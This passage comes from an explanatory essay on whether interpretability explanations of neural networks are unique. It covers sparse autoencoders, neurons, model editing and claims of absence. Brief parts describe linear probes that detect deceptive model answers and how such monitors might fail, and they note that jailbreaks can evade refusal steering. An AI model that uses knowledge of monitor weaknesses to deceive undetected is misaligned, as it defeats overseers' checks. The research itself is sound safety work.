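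The spark can be much higher in language models. With 768 dimensions, it can reach 769, well above the 80 it must exceed for 40 active features. But computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable in general, and real dictionaries may not come close to the maximum. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of features pointing in almost opposite directions. An exactly opposite pair would give a spark of 2, too low even for one active feature if strengths could be negative.

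The condition also assumes that we know the dictionary. If an autoencoder has to learn it, the data must be varied enough to separate the features. Suppose every text activated France and Bordeaux together, in different proportions. The dictionary {France, wine} would then fit all the activations just as well as {France, Bordeaux}. Nelson and colleagues prove that a dictionary and its codes are nearly unique if the reconstruction is good and features that occur together are sufficiently distinct, but they have to assume that no two features always occur together.

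An autoencoder may not recover features even when they exist. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified autoencoder with three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When the features' true strengths were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the autoencoder returned 0.3, 0 and 0. It recovered the features exactly only when they were so rare that two were almost never active at once.

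### Different seeds, different features

In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% recurred between seeds. Someone who studied one of the other features might not have found it in a second run.

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear. In the same year Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary produced by a first, and found that many features split into smaller ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The two dictionaries don't conflict, since one is just more detailed, but the result makes it hard to argue that either lists the model's basic units.

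Xiangchen Song and colleagues argued, also in 2025, that the field should routinely measure feature consistency and try to improve it. Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features on each token, scored about 0.80 on language-model activations. Song and colleagues also proved that a TopK autoencoder with perfect reconstruction would satisfy the spark condition, though real ones never reconstruct perfectly.

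An average similarity of 0.80 is compatible with a recurrence rate of 30%, because the experiments used different models and dictionary sizes, and because an average can be high even when many features lack a good match. For example, if 60% of features had a perfect match and the other 40% had matches of only 0.5, the average would be 0.8.

### Autoencoders built to agree

Wang and colleagues tried to make dictionaries more consistent by giving the features a fixed order. In a standard autoencoder, swapping any two features doesn't change the loss. Their ordered autoencoder has to reconstruct activations from the first feature alone, then from the first two, and so on, which pushes the most useful features to the front. They proved that this recovers the true dictionary in the right order if the spark condition holds and some features occur more often than others.

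They tested the method on artificial data with 100 known features in 80 dimensions. The scores are average cosine similarities after pairing:

| Comparison | Standard autoencoder | Ordered autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs with each other | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| A run with the true features | 0.48 | 0.81 |

The standard autoencoder's runs resemble each other more than they resemble the true features, so they must share some errors. A researcher without access to the true features would see only the 0.57, and could easily take all of that agreement as a sign of accuracy. The ordered runs resemble the true features more than they resemble each other, and their agreement of 0.66 is about what one would expect if their errors were independent, since 0.81 × 0.81 is about 0.66.

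The benefit was mixed on real models. Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on Gemma 2 2B and compared their method with an earlier one that orders features only in large groups. Their method made the order and the early features more consistent, but it made the later features less consistent, enough to worsen the average over the whole dictionary.

Such scores may be misleading when the runs share their starting weights. Wang and colleagues also trained pairs of ordered autoencoders for a small Pythia model on two different collections of text, starting each pair from the same random weights. The dictionaries had a similarity of about 0.8 and almost exactly the same order. They suspect that this is partly because training had barely moved the later features from their starting values. If so, much of the agreement came from the shared starting weights.

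Nelson and colleagues went further in May 2026, making three changes to the TopK design. The first allows negative strengths, so one feature can replace a pair of opposite features. The second penalises dictionaries in which features that are active together point in similar directions. The third replaces the single-step encoder, which selects the active features, with one that refines the selection over five steps.

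The study measured how similar the features were between runs and, after pairing the features, how much two runs overlapped in which features were active on the same input. The artificial data had 4,096 known features, and the real activations came from the Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

| Design | Artificial: similarity | Artificial: active features | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: active features |
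|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the full design gave nearly the same result every time. On Pythia, it reconstructed the activations better than the standard TopK autoencoder but was slightly less consistent. Nelson and colleagues blame the training procedure. Another possibility is that a real model's activations aren't sums of a few directions from a fixed list, in which case no design would recover such a list.

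The Pythia columns also show that runs with similar dictionaries can activate different features on the same token. The TopK dictionaries had a similarity of 0.81, but the overlap in active features was 0.40, so two runs agreed on only about 23 of the 40 features active on each token. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even with identical dictionaries. Using features to explain a particular output requires the active features to be stable across runs, which dictionary similarity does not measure.

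Practical performance isn't a reason to choose one dictionary over another either. When tested on recovering known concepts from Pythia, all four designs had accuracies between 90.6% and 90.9%.

### Going back to neurons

Neurons don't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary, because they are already part of the model. If they were also easy to understand, researchers might not need a learned dictionary.

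Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features. This removes one argument for using autoencoders, and it means that sparsity alone cannot determine which set of units is right.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, made a stronger claim. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of space. A famous example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

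The essay attributes InceptionV1's confusing later layers to its architecture and to weak tools. With an improved architecture but the same model size and training data, Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. This is good evidence that packing was not inevitable in that model, but the essay presents its broader claim about neural networks as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers that claim little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*.

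A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has since provided more detailed evidence for language models. It concludes that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. One of its tests, recounted in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), used a Qwen model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. When the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen subnetworks and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

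Inneratom-ai repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because larger models have far more neurons. An explanation of any one token can therefore get longer even as the share of neurons it involves falls.

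### Inputs and outputs of the same neuron

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John" in both cases, for the tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author.

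In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, their meaning stayed roughly the same across most of those layers. Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

The John neuron is a fixed unit with more than one description. An automated description based on what activates it doesn't mention "John", but the neuron's output is hard to describe without the name. Both descriptions can be accurate because the first covers when the neuron is active and the second covers what it does to the answer, so which one a researcher needs depends on what they want to know.

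Labels based on activation can also depend on the data used to find them. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) studies methods that label a neuron with the closest match from a list of candidate concepts. In one simulation, a concept is present in one image in 1,000 and a neuron is active on 5% of images. The two agree on 95% of images, mostly because the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive. But the concept is present in only 1.8% of the images that activate the neuron. Whether the concept is a good label depends on which figure the researcher uses.

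The amount of data also matters. Yan and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, if a method scores 1,000 candidate labels by their rate of agreement, 10,000 images are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a label within about 0.05 of the best possible score. Several labels may lie within that margin, so they propose repeating the analysis on bootstrap resamples and reporting a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

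### Stable units and units the network uses

Listing a network's neurons gives the same result every time, even if the network's weights are random, so reproducibility can't show that neurons are the units in which a network computes. Better evidence comes from interventions, such as switching neurons off or shifting their outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen by what activates them and what they write can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods can. This shows that the chosen neurons have the expected effects, though other units might have them too.

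Neurons can each have a clear meaning and still be too small a unit for the algorithm. In the hand-built equality network, for example, neurons a and b are both easy to describe, but the algorithm's variable B₁ depends on their sum. A researcher who insisted on one neuron per variable would describe every neuron correctly but miss B₁.

Learned units have the opposite difficulty. An autoencoder can find a direction that combines several neurons, but runs may agree because they share errors or a starting point, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the resulting components also change with the seed.

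A unit that appears in only some runs of an analysis is not necessarily an artefact. A search of the OR gate that tested A and B in random order would return {A} about half the time and {B} the rest, even though both components carry the input to the output every time the network runs.

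## Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues found thousands of incompatible explanations for single tiny networks and asked whether an explanation has to be unique. It might not have to be if we only want to predict or control the network. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about this, and interpretability researchers have taken up pragmatism, pluralism and realism from their debate.

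### Pragmatists, pluralists and realists

Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control a model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, attribute a version of this view to Neel Nanda and other researchers, who proposed in 2025 that the field choose test tasks where success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal. The best argument for this is that internal measures, such as how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations, can look good even when the method reveals little about the model. Wu and colleagues also relied partly on pragmatism in their reply to the subspace-patching "illusion".

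Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. Two explanations may do equally well on the test while only one does well on the real goal, so a pragmatist still needs evidence that rules out the other. This is right, but the evidence doesn't have to single out one mechanism. If ten circuits would all lead to the same predictions in use, a pragmatist has no reason to choose between them.

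Pluralists accept several explanations of the same system if they answer different questions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against "the One True Decomposition". Their best argument comes from the life sciences, where one researcher treats a neuron's firing as a single step and another explains that step by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is the real one. By the same reasoning, researchers need not worry when features split into smaller ones as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows.

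But pluralism helps least in the cases that Méloux and colleagues counted, where the explanations share a goal and a way of simplifying the network. For example, two accounts that place the same logic gate in different neurons describe the network at the same level.

Realists hold that an explanation should describe what actually happens inside the network, so incompatible explanations cannot all be right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends this position with the "no miracles" argument. Hilary Putnam made this argument about science in general, reasoning that scientific theories correctly predict things nobody has yet observed, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth.

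Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice, first to networks and then to explanations of them. A network that does well on new data has probably learned something about the real structure behind the data. Similarly, if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the network's activations at every layer, and its variables pass intervention tests, it probably describes the process the network uses. They conclude that each network has a single ideal explanation, which they call its ur-explanation.

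The argument supports the claim that a very successful explanation is roughly true, but it does not show that only one explanation can be that successful. For example, the explanations based on group representations and on cosets both passed several tests in the networks that combined card shuffles, so the argument would have supported both.

Requiring a match at every layer helps with the OR gate, where A and B each copy the input. An explanation that mentions only A leaves out B's activation, so a faithful explanation has to include both. However, only the full calculation matches everything, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that it is a poor explanation. Any shorter description omits something, and they accept that what to omit depends on the reader's concepts and purposes.

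This brings them close to the pluralists. The two sides would still disagree about two equally detailed explanations offered for the same purpose, because a realist expects some further fact to decide between them. That expectation can motivate useful experiments. Stander and colleagues found an experiment that separated the two accounts of card shuffling, and someone content with either account's predictions would have had little reason to look for it.

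Geiger and colleagues take an intermediate position. They consider control enough to call an algorithm implemented, but not enough to call it a good explanation.

Researchers often make realist claims when their evidence supports only pragmatist ones. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the experiments supported. A typical example is calling some components "the circuit" after showing only that changing them changes the output. The pilot study classified claims largely by their verbs, and some authors may use a verb like "encodes" loosely.

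### Equivalent formulations and rival theories

Physicists have long used two formulations of classical mechanics side by side. Méloux and colleagues cite Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics as theories that posit different entities but make identical predictions. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v, the Lagrangian is

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

The Hamiltonian uses momentum p instead of velocity:

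H = p²/2m + ½kx²

If p = mv, then the Hamiltonian H equals pv − L, where L is the Lagrangian. Every statement in one formulation can be translated into the other, including statements about what would happen if someone pushed the mass or replaced the spring. No experiment could favour either, so it is natural to treat them as two forms of one theory.

Rival theories share only some of their predictions. Around 1700, both the particle theory and the wave theory of light could explain why light bends when it enters water. But the particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory that it travels more slowly. In 1850, Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water.

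Some interpretations of networks resemble the two forms of mechanics. Two descriptions of an attention head can use different coordinates for its queries and keys, and an invertible matrix converts one description into the other. The resemblance is weaker for the XOR network whose output neuron can be read as either an OR gate or an AND gate. The two variables in the AND reading distinguish the input (0, 0) from (1, 1), but those in the OR reading do not, so the OR variables do not determine the AND variables.

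Two circuits in one network are usually more like rival theories. In the OR gate, a researcher can change either A or B without changing the other, and the circuits {A} and {B} then predict different outputs, so statements about A can't be translated into statements about B. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for indirect object identification each have more than a thousand edges that the other lacks, so researchers can cut one group of edges and leave the other intact. Both circuits can be sufficient for the behaviour. But if someone claims that each is the whole mechanism, experiments can show that at least one of those claims is false, which they can't do for the two forms of mechanics.

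### Degeneracy in biology

Biologists treat degeneracy as a finding about living things. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined it in 2001 as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. In the genetic code, for example, six different three-letter sequences stand for the amino acid leucine. Edelman and Gally argued that biological systems have degeneracy at every level, and that natural selection both requires and inevitably produces it.

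In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit that generates the pyloric rhythm, which drives stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Versions with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

A more recent simulation, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, produced a set of model circuits whose neurons all started and stopped firing in the same order, but seven of the 15 parameters each spanned more than 94% of their allowed range. Some combinations of values may still fail, because one parameter may have to compensate for another, as when two weights can each take almost any value but must multiply to 6. The sample was too small to show how the parameters depended on one another.

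Prinz and colleagues suggested that healthy animals may differ considerably in these parameters. They did not conclude that an individual crab has no definite mechanism. Other researchers have since looked for facts about the whole set of working circuits, such as the one stated in the title of *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*.

Disturbing a circuit can also expose differences that its normal activity hides. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons. This shifts the timing of the cycle in ways that reveal how strongly individual neurons are connected.

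The simulations are closer to retraining a network many times than to finding two circuits in one network, because each crab has its own synapses, just as each trained model has its own weights. The biological evidence is therefore a good reason to report a range of mechanisms for a type of network, but not to accept two incompatible accounts of a single network.

### Editing a fact without finding it

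Model editing is a good test of pragmatism because its users mainly want a result. If a model answers that the Space Needle is in Seattle, an editor might change its weights so that it answers "Paris". It seems natural to find where the model stores the fact and edit there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using 652 facts that it already knew. They located each fact by causal tracing, which has three steps:

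1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations.
2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". In this example, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one token, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The researchers then edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes one MLP layer's weights to make the model give a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised that answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits to a layer generally worked no better for the facts that tracing placed there. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers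 it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate partly explains this result. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance. Although much of the variance remained unexplained, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

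Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information carried by other layers. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They do not think causal tracing is wrong, because it measures where a model carries a fact during a normal run, while an editor needs to know where a change would alter the answer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the fact. Their experiments used short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so the result may not hold for other kinds of knowledge.

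Later work suggests that the kind of localisation matters. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Phillip Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared editing components chosen for their effect on the output with editing components that look up the fact. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the format of the question changed or when someone tried to retrain the model on the old fact. Changing the answer to one prompt therefore doesn't require knowing the mechanism, but knowing it can help make the edit last.

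### Monitoring and steering

Joshi and colleagues suggest that some uses of interpretability can tolerate more ambiguity than others. Suppose a layer stores two quantities, a and b, and someone describes them instead as u = a + b and v = a − b. A monitor for a can calculate it as (u + v)/2, so either description is good enough. Steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, may need only the group of coordinates that carries a concept. Editing one quantity without disturbing others requires the individual coordinates, because raising u by 1 with v held fixed raises both a and b by ½.

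On this account, editing requires the most precise identification, yet ROME succeeded at almost every layer. That success is consistent with the account because the score measured only whether the new answer became likely. Precision matters more for avoiding side effects, such as changing the model's answers about other buildings.

Monitors can work well without a known mechanism. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise deceptive answers from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They did not need to know which components produced the deception. But they did not consider the probe good enough as a robust defence. If a probe relies on something that merely accompanies deception, it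 may fail when one occurs without the other. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed when the data changed.

Steering does not require a unique mechanism either. In Shone and Dunlap's 2026 experiments, selected neurons and trained methods steered a model about equally well, so someone who wants to change its behaviour can use either. Joshi and colleagues say this kind of success identifies a "control handle". If adding a direction makes a model refuse harmful requests, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but the direction may not be the model's own refusal mechanism, and steering may not work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards.

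### Claims of absence

Uniqueness matters much more when someone claims that a model has no mechanism for something, such as deceiving its users. Researchers can show that a mechanism exists by finding one working circuit, but to show that none exists they have to rule out every possible circuit.

Removing one circuit cannot show that it is the only one that produces a behaviour. If the behaviour continues, the model has another circuit for it. If the behaviour stops, the researcher may have removed a part that other circuits also use. A second circuit may also respond only to inputs that the researcher did not test. For example, if a circuit is active on one input in a million, it takes about 3 million random inputs to have a 95% chance of activating it at least once.

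Neuroscientists have faced similar problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing normally, but they recover after researchers permanently destroy the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other parts of the circuit, so the immediate loss of normal song did not show that singing depended on that region. Ablating part of a language model is also a sudden change, and the model has no chance to adjust its weights before the test.

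In the other experiment, mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in a region on both sides of the brain predicted which movement the mouse would make. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggested that either side could maintain the plan and help restore it in the other.

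Silencing both sides was informative because the researchers already knew where to look for the backup. In a language model, a backup could be in any of thousands of components, and silencing two known routes does not rule out a third. Researchers can be more confident in narrower claims, such as "removing these two circuits together stops the behaviour on these 10,000 prompts". They can also train the altered model briefly to see whether the behaviour returns. A quick return would suggest that much of the mechanism survived, although a slow one would not prove that the mechanism was gone.

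### A proposed logic of inference

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for moving from experiments to claims about mechanisms, plus a preliminary one about measurement. Each could help with an ambiguity that researchers have met in practice:

| Principle | Ambiguity it could reduce |
|---|---|
| 0. Ask how far the result depends on the way it was measured | Two kinds of ablation lead to opposite conclusions about a neuron |
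| 1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis | Neurons, features and groups of neurons all seem to be the right parts |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information that the network uses | A probe finds a variable that plays no part in the behaviour |
| 3. Separate whether a component matters from what it does | Ablation cannot show whether a later part is a backup or has stopped suppressing the answer |
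| 4. Work out how the components' roles depend on one another | Two circuits could be separate routes or samples of one route |
| 5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the unit | Features change with the random seed |

Principle 4 would probably help most in choosing between rival circuits. It calls for planning combinations of interventions so that each possible organisation would produce a different pattern of results, as with the one-sided and two-sided silencing in mice. Nobody has yet run such a test on Chen and colleagues' two circuits.

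Principle 5 can turn an unstable result into a more modest but reliable one. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders in which individual features varied between training runs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. A researcher could then make claims about the subspaces without claiming that any one feature in them is real.

Vaguer descriptions are usually more stable, but they can leave out the mechanism. For example, "it adds" describes every network that adds correctly without explaining how any of them does it. Hu and colleagues recommend moving between levels of description as evidence comes in, but they do not specify how much evidence each step needs or give a rule for when a description has become too abstract to count as a mechanism.

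Their principles also cannot distinguish between descriptions that predict the same result for every possible experiment, such as two choices of coordinates for one attention head. Following all of the principles would not single out {A} or {B} in the OR gate either, where a complete explanation has to mention both.
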